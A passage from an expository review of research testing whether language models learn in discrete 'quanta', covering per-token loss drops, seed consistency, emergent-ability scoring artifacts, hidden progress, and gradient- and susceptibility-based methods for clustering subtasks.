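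For real text, however, the evidence is averages, which can hide wide variation within each group. A drop that is ten times as steep has a pulse ten times as high, so a minority of steep drops can determine the peak of the average while many gradual ones form a low, wide base. The gaps between checkpoints also limit how narrow a pulse can appear, which might make the earliest drops look wider than they are. The distribution of widths at each learning time would be stronger evidence than the average pulse.

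### Training on what the model is about to learn

Learning times may be useful for choosing data even if the shape of the curves is in doubt. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They ranked text samples by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and divided the samples into ten groups. Then they resumed training at step 2,000 with more text from the highest-ranked groups and less from the lowest. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

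This shows that learning times help identify which text is worth training on at a given moment, and that they remain useful when the mixture changes. It is not evidence for steps, because any method that identifies text on which the loss is about to fall should have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues got about the same gain, roughly 12% faster training, in another experiment that used smooth curves. They fitted a power law to the loss of each whole sample, extended it to predict how much further the loss would fall, and favoured the samples with the largest predicted fall. A sample contains many tokens, so its average loss could be smooth even if the loss on each token fell in a step. But the gain clearly doesn't depend on knowing the shape of the curves for single tokens.

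In the more tightly controlled arithmetic task, each example was an expression of length 1 to 10, built from additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. When all lengths were equally common, the mean loss fell nearly in a straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the idea that the distribution of difficulty in the data shapes the loss curve, at least when every example has one right answer and partial knowledge helps little.

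Wang and colleagues also gave some of these examples random wrong answers and trained for another 10,000 steps. Putting wrong answers on 5% of the training set, all on examples that the reference model never learned, barely changed the validation loss. It seems the model was learning little from the correct answers to those examples either, as one would expect on a real plateau.

When they instead moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability to examples with learning times just after the restart, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The drops came earlier, but the height of the pulses hardly changed. This again disagrees with the solvable model, in which the pulses would also have become higher. The result is closer to a threshold, where a drop of roughly fixed shape happens once the model has had enough of the right examples. It is unknown whether learning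 from real text works the same way, because Wang and colleagues did not report the corresponding measurements for their 11% experiment.

### The same curves in different runs

It is easier to tell whether a drop in one training run is noise than to determine the drop's exact shape. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter network five times, each time with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and used them to track the loss on a million tokens held out from training.

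Sudden changes were common, and they tended to recur in all five runs. The typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. This largely resolves the concern about noise left open by the Pythia study, at least for changes during the training of a small model. Each run saw the text in a different order, so no particular document can have caused a change that happened at the same point in every run.

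Chang and colleagues also argue that some abilities depend on earlier ones. The mix of training text stays the same throughout, so they reason that if a model suddenly gets better at a token halfway through, something about the model must have changed. Some abilities may well depend on earlier ones, but their curves don't establish this. The independent skills in the solvable model of Nam and colleagues also rise late, suddenly and at predictable times, because each one starts out so weak. The regularity of the curves doesn't favour steps over slopes either, since a gradual curve can recur just as reliably as a sudden one.

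Unlike sigmoids, many of the curves in this study have peaks and dips, so Chang and colleagues fitted a curve of 25 straight pieces to each token. For some tokens, the loss rises a lot before it ends up low. Of the million tokens, 269 were both among the 5% that the models predicted best in the end and among the 5% with the largest total increases in loss along the way. For 92% of these, the loss at some point jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later fell again.

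The loss shows large increases on the token "lane" in a text about an app-building tool called fastlane, where it follows "fastlane handles tedious tasks so fast". The peaks and dips are similar in all five runs. A plausible explanation is that ordinary English makes "lane" unlikely after "so fast", while copying from earlier in the text makes it likely, so getting better at the first skill raises the loss and getting better at the second lowers it. If so, a rise in the loss doesn't mean that the model has lost a quantum, and a test that looks only for single downward steps would misclassify such a token.

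The regularity appears in more than one kind of network. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained 18 small models, including transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use standard attention. When these small models were trained on the same text in the same order, the probabilities they gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every step from the 80th onwards, even between different architectures.

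Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because any two models that have learned which words are common will largely agree. Early in training, models have learned little else. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens that Chang and colleagues' models generated were "the", commas or full stops.

Michaelov and colleagues compared the models with n-gram statistics, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it. During training, the predictions of all the models were closest first to word frequencies, then to two-word statistics, then to three-word statistics, and so on up to five. Three simple quantities (a word's frequency, its five-word statistics and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions when word frequency had its greatest influence. They still explained at least half of the variance later, even in the largest models.

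These phases overlap, and the influence of each statistic rises and falls continuously. The loss on a single token can still drop sharply within them. For example, the loss on "States" after "United" should fall when a model starts to use word pairs. The phases could therefore explain many of the early drops without quanta. They don't rule out quanta, because each common word pair could count as a piece of knowledge that a model either has or lacks. But a shared order of learning is not specific evidence of discrete skills, because the statistics of text already lead very different networks to learn in a similar order.

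### From a step to a skill

Even if a token's loss falls in one clean step with every seed, that step might not correspond to a quantum. When a model learns to predict "States" after "United", it might have learned one fact about one phrase, or it might have become able to use the previous word in general, which would help with thousands of other tokens. The loss curve for "States" could look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, one has to find out which other tokens improved and whether the model uses the same mechanism to predict them.

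That two tokens improve at the same time is weak evidence that they depend on the same skill. If the learning times of a million tokens were spread evenly over the 221 intervals between Chang and colleagues' checkpoints, about 4,500 tokens would be learned in each interval, most of them presumably unrelated. Methods that group tokens by the full shape of their curves use more information, but they can still group unrelated tokens together when different skills happen to develop in parallel.

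A token whose loss falls in a single step may still rely on several quanta. In explaining why the spectrum has a long tail, Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned all the regularities needed to predict it, so its learning time is that of the slowest regularity. If the regularities don't help predict the token until the model has learned all of them, the loss falls in one step, and the token looks monogenic although it is polygenic. Counting the steps would then give too few quanta.

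A token's measured learning time can reflect little more than how common the token is. Chang and colleagues define a token's age of acquisition as the point where its fitted loss curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is about 15.6 bits, so if the loss on a token eventually falls to 2 bits, the halfway point is 8.8 bits. A model that ignores the context and always gives this token a probability of 1%, its share of all text, already has a loss of 6.6 bits, so it passes the halfway point before it has learned anything about when the token is appropriate.

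This seems to be the usual case. In a regression over all million tokens, frequency alone explained 76% of the variance in age of acquisition, and the five-word statistics added only 0.1 percentage points. Some tokens have an early age of acquisition although the models never learn them. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens that were among the earliest 1% by this measure and also among the 1% least likely given the preceding four words. For 96% of them, the loss never improved on chance by more than 5%. The centre of a sigmoid is a better measure here because it follows the largest drop in loss rather than the distance from chance, but a fit can still place a centre on a curve where the model learns almost nothing.

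A model may also reach the same loss at two points in training by different means, as Chang and colleagues point out. It might, for instance, rely first on word frequency and later on the meaning of the passage. A new mechanism could then replace an old one without producing a step in the curve.

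## Can gradual learning look sudden?

Researchers use the word "discrete" in at least three senses. It can describe a loss curve that falls sharply, either during training or from one model size to the next. It can describe outcomes that fall into two groups, so that models differing only in their seed either have a skill or lack it, with few in between. It can also describe a mechanism inside the network that is either present or absent. A sudden drop in a token's loss is discrete in the first sense, but it doesn't show that the network itself changed suddenly, and it may not show that a model either has a skill or lacks it.

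Any of these can occur without the others. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied caused a sharp drop in loss, but they formed in all of the networks with more than one layer, so the runs did not split into two groups. Two runs could drift slowly towards different grammatical rules and end up far apart without a step in either loss curve. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, the first few skills seem to arrive abruptly even though each one grows continuously from the start of training. A network might also complete a mechanism that its later layers only gradually learn to use. The mechanism would then be either present or absent, but the loss would decline slowly.

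### Scores that turn slopes into jumps

Much of the excitement about sudden abilities came from jumps in benchmark scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

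| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy per token from 50% to 60% adds half a percentage point to the score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds more than 55. The score rises smoothly with accuracy per token, but its low values are hard to tell from zero. On a test of 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy per token would more likely than not get every answer wrong. If researchers test only a few model sizes, the score seems to stay at zero and then rise suddenly.

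When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement looked much smoother. The loss also changes smoothly. In the example above, the total loss on the ten tokens is −10 ln p, which falls from 6.9 nats at 50% per-token accuracy to 5.1 at 60% and 1.1 at 90%.

This is a good reason not to treat a jump in a benchmark score as evidence for quanta. It doesn't explain the steps from the previous section, because those were in the loss on single tokens, which has no threshold. But even a loss curve can look sharper than it is if the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Suppose a token's loss falls steadily over the second half of a 100,000-step run. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, that decline takes up only 6% of the width.

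### Can many small steps be tested?

A defender of the quanta hypothesis can explain smooth probabilities, which seem to count against it, by arguing that most answers are polygenic, meaning that several quanta affect each one. If twenty quanta each lower the loss on an answer by 0.1 nats, together they raise its probability from 10% to about 74%, but each one raises it by only about a tenth of its current value. With only a handful of model sizes, nobody could distinguish these small steps from a smooth increase.

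The reply draws on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which examined the probabilities models gave to answers on some multiple-choice tasks where accuracy had jumped. At sizes where accuracy was still near chance, larger models already gave the right answers a higher probability than smaller models did, but they also gave the wrong answers a higher probability. Accuracy rose once the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged. For instance, if a model raises the probability of each of four options from 1% to 5%, the loss on the right one falls from 4.6 to 3.0 nats, but accuracy stays at chance because the four options are still equally probable.

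In terms of quanta, a model might first learn what kind of answer the question calls for, which raises the probability of all the options, and only later learn something that favours the right one. This is a plausible account of the data, but a model that improved continuously, first at recognising the form of an answer and then at choosing between the options, would produce the same probabilities.

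The reply also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute. If a token can rely on any number of quanta with arbitrarily small effects, some set of steps will fit any declining loss curve. No loss curve on a single token could then be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is testable again if it predicts how groups of tokens behave, for instance that all the tokens of a subtask improve together. It would also be testable if it set a minimum step size, which the strong version does not. For example, the claim that half of the total improvement comes from drops of at least 0.5 nats, each completed within a tenth of the training so far, could turn out to be false.

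### What changes with the seed

Michaud's 2026 essay reports a more direct check, which compared 160-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different seeds. On many tokens whose loss had seemed to drop sharply, the models showed partial progress that varied with the seed. If each of these tokens relied on a single all-or-nothing skill, every model's loss on a given token should have been near its value before the drop or its value after.

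This is probably the hardest result to reconcile with the simple picture, since it comes from the same family of models in which Michaud and colleagues first looked for steps. Polygenic tokens could still explain it, because different seeds may have learned different subsets of the quanta involved. Five quanta with unequal effects allow 32 levels of loss, and a little noise would blur these into a continuum. But this is the same explanation as before, and it is just as hard to test.

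Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared single tokens in three runs with different seeds and found that the drops had very similar timing and shapes. However, their examples are tokens chosen as representative, so it is unclear how many tokens behave this way. The comparison comes from their study of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about nine times as many as Pythia-160m, so size could explain some of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues' earlier finding that a token's curve recurs in every run is compatible with either result, because two curves for the same token can be much more alike than curves for different tokens and still end at noticeably different losses.

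*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) has since added 45 training runs of the smaller Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed changes both the initial parameters and how the text is divided into batches. Average benchmark accuracy varied little between seeds, except for two outlying runs of the 410-million-parameter model in which the training loss had spiked.

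The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. Equal scores therefore don't imply that two models answer the same questions correctly. This doesn't prove that the models have different skills, because two models that are both guessing will also disagree.

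*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions themselves, using five of the ten seeds and 4,662 tokens from The Pile. It measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between models, which is zero when two models give the same probability to every possible next token and grows as their predictions differ. Between steps 16 and 256, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. The models then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while they began to use context. Their average loss fell during both periods, so they were getting better in different ways.

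After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. The seed mattered least for common tokens and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. This matters for the quanta hypothesis, in which most later progress comes from rare skills. Seed 3, one of the five used, is also one of the two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues identified at 410 million parameters. Four of the ten pairs at that size include it, so the disagreement there may be overstated.

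However, an average divergence can't show whether the outcomes are discrete. Models that fall into two groups, one giving the right word a high probability and the other a low one, can have the same average divergence as models whose probabilities are spread evenly over a wide range. Fehlauer and colleagues did not test for groups, and five seeds would have been too few to find them reliably.

### Two groups of training runs

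Distinct groups of runs do appear in small models trained on artificial tasks, where it is practical to train hundreds of models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed.

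As the networks grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. If the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average over many runs rises evenly. But anyone who trains only one model per size gets a series of failures and successes, which can easily look like a threshold. In a similar counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found some seeds where accuracy jumped with size and others where it rose almost in a straight line. Neither curve means much on its own, because the same seed number at two sizes produces unrelated starting parameters.

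So the outcome of each run can be all or nothing even though the effect of size is gradual. There was also a real threshold at three layers. No network with fewer layers learned to add longer numbers, while some with three did so very well. Success became likely only in considerably larger networks.

All-or-nothing scoring did not create these groups. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in an answer, averaged over the test answers. The addition runs still formed two groups. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out, so the distribution looked more like one tight group with a long tail.

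They also trained 80 small models at a time to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data were compatible with both rules. Most six-layer models applied the right rule nearly every time, and some applied the simpler one nearly every time. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently.

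These results have limited bearing on the quanta hypothesis. The addition and question tests both use inputs unlike the training data, and the training loss does little to determine which solution a model applies to such inputs. On the counting task, single-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on longer ones. The quanta hypothesis is about loss on ordinary text, which resembles the training data, so models are under much stronger pressure to find the same solution. In the question task, both groups also learned a rule, but not the same one. A list of ones and zeros could record which rule each model learned, but a model's size would not determine which skills it has.

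The experiment with a full-sized vocabulary and real text used 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. To avoid training each one from scratch, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The loss on the answers had several peaks, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). However, the main difference between the groups was whether a model had relearned to reply in the multiple-choice format. The copies shared most of their original parameters, so the experiment can't show how much independently trained models would vary.

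The distribution of training loss across the 80 models had a single, nearly symmetric peak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the groups are specific to abilities that seem to emerge suddenly, but an average over many tokens would look like this in any case. If a thousand independent skills were each present in about half of the runs, their combined effect on the average loss would be almost normally distributed. A single peak in the average is therefore weak evidence about individual tokens, as is a smooth scaling law.

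### Progress while the loss is flat

A sharp drop in the loss can be the end of a long, gradual process. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed this for the parity problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. During the plateau before the drop, each training step slightly favours the relevant bits, so their weights gradually grow larger than the others while the network's answers are still no better than guesses. The network therefore doesn't find the right combination of bits by random search. A measure based on the weights improves throughout the plateau.

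In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for recognisable intermediate results, not just changes in the weights. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and several graph problems. On six of the tasks, the loss of the best models barely improved over a wide range of training compute, then fell rapidly. The loss followed a similar pattern within single training runs.

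Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the networks had learned before the loss dropped. These are simple classifiers that predict a particular quantity from a network's activations, such as the carry from the previous column in addition. While the loss was still flat, the probes could often predict the carry for the early columns, and did so better than the same probes applied to a network with random parameters. The paper calls features that are detectable this early "quiet features". Other features became detectable only during or after the drop.

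They explain the plateau by the tasks being all-or-nothing. In binary addition, each digit of the sum is the parity of the two digits above it and the carry. A network that has worked out the carry but not yet combined it with both digits can do no better than guess, just as in the parity problem. Averaging the loss over digits may also hide early gains. A sum of two 16-bit numbers has 17 digits, so mastering one of them would lower the average loss by only about 6%, which is easy to overlook beside a later fall to almost zero.

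Naidu and colleagues then removed the activation direction that a probe used to read the carry. In a model trained on 16-bit addition, the loss rose from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. But with such a low initial loss, the model must already have passed the drop. The experiment therefore shows that the finished solution depends on the carry, but doesn't show that the early version of the carry contributed to that solution. In fact, many quiet features became harder to read again in the models with the most training computation, perhaps because the networks had switched to a different representation. Removing a copy of one input digit had no effect at 16 bits, although it did at 32 and 64.

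Hidden progress doesn't undermine the derivation of the scaling law, which depends only on when the loss falls. It is more of a problem for the definition of a quantum as an indivisible module. A network that learns to compute carries long before it can add has learned at least two mechanisms, even though the loss drops only once. Gradient descent changes the parameters only slightly at each step, so there is probably some gradual measure of progress behind every sudden drop. It is unclear how often such progress stays hidden in ordinary text, where partial knowledge usually lowers the loss right away.

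### Looking for clusters on single tokens

The best way to separate these possibilities would be to train many models with different seeds at each of several sizes and look at the distribution of their losses on each token. If a token relies on one skill that models either learn or fail to learn by chance, its losses should form two clusters with a gap between them. As model size increases, more models should fall in the lower cluster, while the clusters themselves stay roughly where they are. If learning is gradual, the losses should form one cluster that moves down as size increases. A token that relies on two or three quanta should have several clusters, and one that relies on dozens would look the same as gradual learning.

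A single cluster would not rule out sudden learning, however. If all runs learn a skill at nearly the same step, at almost any checkpoint either all or none of them have it. Two clusters can also be temporary if some runs are only slightly ahead of others. One would therefore also need closely spaced checkpoints to see how long the loss takes to drop in each run and whether the runs in the upper cluster eventually catch up. Probes or measures based on the weights could show whether a mechanism was already forming before the drop.

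The main obstacle is the number of seeds. If a tenth of all runs learn a skill, the chance that none of the seeds learns it is 35% with ten seeds and about 0.02% with eighty. With so many tokens, some will also show clusters by chance. Researchers could guard against this by selecting tokens with half of the seeds and checking them with the other half.

Nobody has trained eighty language models from scratch at each of several realistic sizes, but the PolyPythias would allow a rough version of the experiment with ten seeds per size. Ten losses are too few to show that the losses on a single token form two clusters. But if fifty tokens rely on the same skill, models that do badly on one should do badly on the rest, and ten models might be enough to reveal that pattern. This test requires first identifying which tokens rely on the same skill.

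## Can subtasks be found by clustering predictions?

The token a model predicts is a poor guide to the skill behind the prediction. A model might predict a newline because a paragraph has ended, because a line of code is complete or because the text has a fixed line width, and these may well be separate skills. But continuing a numbered list is presumably one skill, even though the next token can be any number.

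Michaud and colleagues therefore tried to group predictions by how the model makes them. Their algorithm, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), starts with the gradient of the loss on each token. Suppose a network uses one set of parameters to continue numbered lists and another to end lines. A small change to the first set would alter the loss on "8" after "7" and on "13" after "12", but not the loss on a newline. The gradients for the two numbers would therefore have large entries for the same parameters, while the newline's large entries would be for different ones. Similar gradients would then suggest similar mechanisms, though Michaud and colleagues concede that this is a crude proxy.

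### How the algorithm works

QDG begins with tokens that the model predicts well. Michaud and colleagues required a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the right token a probability above 90%. If the model can't predict a token, it has no successful mechanism to group the token by. They also suspected that tokens with a very low loss are more likely to be monogenic, which matters because the algorithm puts each token in exactly one cluster.

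For each token, the algorithm computes the gradient for the parameters in the attention and feedforward layers. It leaves out the input and output embeddings, which have many parameters and whose gradients may reflect the input or output token more than the computation in between. It also leaves out the normalisation layers, whose gradients were less informative in small experiments.

The next step is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters. The length depends largely on how much probability the model still gives to wrong tokens, so two tokens that rely on the same parameters can have gradients of very different lengths.

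The dot product of two normalised gradients is the cosine c of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Clustering algorithms of the kind used here need similarities that are never negative, so QDG converts the cosine into an angular similarity, usually defined as

1 − arccos(c)/π.

This is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for right angles and 0 for opposite directions.

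As an illustration, take a network with only three parameters and the following gradients:

- "8" after "7": (3, 4, 0)
- "13" after "12": (0.4, 0.3, 0)
- a newline at the end of a full line: (0, 0, 2)

Without normalisation, the second gradient is closer to the third (a distance of 2.1) than to the first (4.5) because it is short. Dividing each gradient by its length (5, 0.5 and 2) gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two number gradients have a cosine of 0.96, so their angular similarity is 0.91. The newline gradient has a cosine of 0 and an angular similarity of 0.5 with both. With two clusters, the numbers go into one and the newline into the other.

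With thousands of tokens, the groups are less obvious, and QDG finds them by spectral clustering. This method treats the tokens as points in a network, where the similarity between two tokens sets the strength of their link, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the similarities, which give each token a short list of coordinates. Tokens with strong links, direct or through other tokens, get similar coordinates. The k-means algorithm then divides the tokens into a preset number of groups, assigning each token to the group with the nearest centre.

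### What the clusters contain

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to 10,000 tokens from The Pile, using the smallest of their Pythia models (19 million parameters). They requested 400 clusters, so the average cluster had 25 tokens.

Many, but not all, of the clusters were coherent. One consisted of number sequences in which the model had to predict the next number, so it contained many different tokens. Another contained newlines in text with a limited line length, where predicting a newline requires tracking the length of the current line. Most clusters involved predicting one particular token. Michaud and colleagues read through these and usually found a coherent reason for predicting that token across all the examples in a cluster.

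The share of clusters that were coherent was not measured, and the published examples are a selection. Some incoherent clusters are expected, because the algorithm has to assign every token to a cluster, including tokens that have little in common with any others in the sample.

They also tried QDG on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, with a looser limit of 1 bit (a probability of at least 50%). One of the 400 clusters contained only "time" after "Once upon a". Sorting tokens by the three preceding words would also have produced this cluster. Others contained the comma after openings such as "Soon" or "All of a sudden", the quotation mark that begins a character's reply, and nouns that had already appeared in the story, such as "door", "wagon" and "letter". The noun cluster is the most interesting because its members differ in both the predicted token and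 the words just before it.

Clustering by gradient tends to group tokens by output, even when the output layer's parameters are left out, because every gradient is computed from an error signal that starts at the output. For each token in the vocabulary, the signal is the probability the model gave it, with one subtracted for the right token. If the right token is a comma, the signal is negative for the comma and positive for everything else. This signal travels back through the output layer into the rest of the network. Two predictions of a comma therefore start from similar signals even if different mechanisms produced them, while predictions of "8" and "13" start from different signals even if one mechanism produced both.

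This may be why QDG had trouble with copying. Michaud and colleagues excluded any token that completed a three-token sequence that had already appeared in the text. Such tokens were very common, and QDG did not group them well in early experiments. That is a bad sign for the method, because the induction heads behind such copying are the best-documented candidates for quanta. The cluster of repeated nouns in TinyStories suggests that gradients can sometimes group such tokens, but not reliably.

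Michaud and colleagues ran one check on data where they knew which subtask each example belonged to. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on multitask sparse parity, chose 10,000 examples with nearly zero loss and compared their gradients. Examples of the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than examples of different subtasks.

However, this case was unusually easy because the gradients partly reveal the subtask whatever the network does with the input. When an input bit is 0, the gradient is zero for all the weights attached to it. Each subtask has its own control bit, so the weights attached to that bit have a nonzero gradient only on examples of that subtask. For text, Michaud and colleagues had excluded the embeddings to avoid much the same problem, but for parity they used all the parameters. They didn't report how often the clusters matched the subtasks, and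 the cluster sizes did not accurately reproduce the subtasks' known frequencies.

### Splitting the loss by direction

A token that relies on several quanta doesn't belong in a single cluster. To deal with this, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss on each token into parts before clustering. Its method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), uses the whole of training, whereas QDG uses only the final model.

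Training moves a network through the space of its possible parameters. If the move between two checkpoints is small, one can estimate how much of the change in a token's loss is due to movement along a particular direction b:

change due to b ≈ (b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · change in the parameters).

For example, suppose the network moves 0.1 units along a direction in which the token's loss falls by 2 nats per unit. This lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. If the network also moves 0.05 units along another direction, in which the loss rises by 1 nat per unit, this adds 0.05 nats, and the total change is −0.15 nats. Adding up the changes due to b over all of training gives a curve for each token, called the projected loss, which can drop sharply even while the actual loss declines smoothly. POLCA also corrects for curvature, since the gradient changes as the parameters move.

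The method needs a set of directions at right angles to each other. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the average loss curves strongly, on the theory that these separate different kinds of examples. At regular intervals in training, they computed the direction in which the loss curved most strongly, out of those at right angles to all the earlier ones. Parameters often oscillate along such directions without making progress, so the researchers discarded any direction along which movement had not lowered the average loss by the end of training.

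They then clustered the tokens separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters. For each direction, they dropped the tokens whose projected loss had risen and grouped the rest by their curves with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and sets isolated curves aside as outliers.

The main test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The skills for this task are known in advance. The model must produce each of the four digits of the answer and, for some digits, add a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 5,000 output digits and computed 50 directions.

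Clustering the raw loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned the positions at different times. It did not separate digits with a carry from digits without one. In its best cluster, 51.4% of the digits had a carry, compared with 97.3% in the best POLCA cluster. The 51.4% is hardly better than chance, since 45% of the tens digits and 49.5% of the hundreds digits receive a carry when the digits are random.

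| Curves used for clustering | Digits with a carry in the purest cluster | Share of all carries in that cluster | Clusters with a late bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 51.4% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single parameters | 79.2% | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss change along random directions | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |
| Curved directions, from checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
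| Curved directions (POLCA) | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |

The comparison with raw loss is biased in POLCA's favor. Raw curves produce one set of clusters, while POLCA produces a set for each of up to 50 directions, and the table shows the purest cluster among all of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering settings on this task and chose the type of direction that worked best on it. Random directions gave about as many chances to find a pure cluster, and their best one reached 90.2%. So splitting up the loss seems to help a lot with finding carries, and choosing curved directions seems to add comparatively little.

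The curved directions have a much clearer advantage in the last column. That column counts the clusters whose projected loss bends most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these hidden breakthroughs. But every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, so this measure, like a fitted sigmoid, shows when the main change happens but not whether it is sudden.

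The formula also makes it likely that the projected losses of different tokens will change at the same time, because the network's movement along b is the same for every token and only the gradient differs. If the network moves abruptly along b at step 2,000, the projected loss changes abruptly at step 2,000 for every token that is sensitive to b. Simultaneous abrupt changes in many tokens' projected losses are therefore much weaker evidence for a common skill than simultaneous abrupt changes in their actual losses. Kangaslahti and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that such a breakthrough points to a concept that the model either knows or doesn't know. They didn't check whether the model had partial knowledge of the concept before or after the breakthrough.

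For English, they trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They discarded four directions because the average loss rose. A program labelled each cluster by the parts of speech of its tokens and of the three tokens before each one. In 22 of the remaining 26 directions, at least one cluster had a simple label, meaning that one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of the cluster at one of these positions.

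The researchers then refined these labels by hand, using the ten examples closest to the centre of each cluster. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had a cluster of appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France") and a cluster of similar phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. The projected loss of one of these two clusters rose when that of the other fell. This may be because a change that favours one construction after a comma makes the other less likely.

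By comparison, clustering the raw loss curves revealed only one simple skill, completing multi-token nouns, and showed sudden drops only very early in training. POLCA clearly finds more structure, but it is harder to tell how much of it consists of skills, because Kangaslahti and colleagues did not label random groups of tokens in the same way. Labels based on parts of speech also favour grammar over, say, factual knowledge.

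### Susceptibilities

QDG compares gradients with millions of entries, which limits how many tokens it can cluster. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead described each token with one number per attention head, and clustered 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of The Pile. It used Pythia-14M, an even smaller Pythia model.

These numbers are called susceptibilities. To estimate them, Gordon and colleagues sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model, using noisy training steps that stay close to the original parameters. The susceptibility of token y in context x for attention head C is

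χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L],

where φ_C is a quantity that depends on the state of head C, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over the altered versions. It measures whether the loss on this particular token, compared with the average, goes up or down together with φ_C. In theory, it also predicts how the head would respond if the token became slightly more common in that context in the training data. Two tokens with similar susceptibilities for all heads presumably rely on the heads in similar ways.

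The clustering algorithm linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to the outside. A group's conductance is roughly the share of its links that lead outside the group, so conductance is close to 1 for a random group and much lower for a tight one. After each search, the algorithm removed the tokens it had found and started again from another point. Researchers don't have to fix the number of clusters in advance, although that number still depends on how many neighbours each token is linked to and how low the conductance must be. Tokens without a clear group can remain unclustered.

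This produced 510 clusters. Many separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for italics, or "00" in a time of day and "00" in a hexadecimal number. Others combine different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the names of months and seasons. One cluster contains newlines in text with a limited line length, so two rather different methods found the same behaviour in two models.

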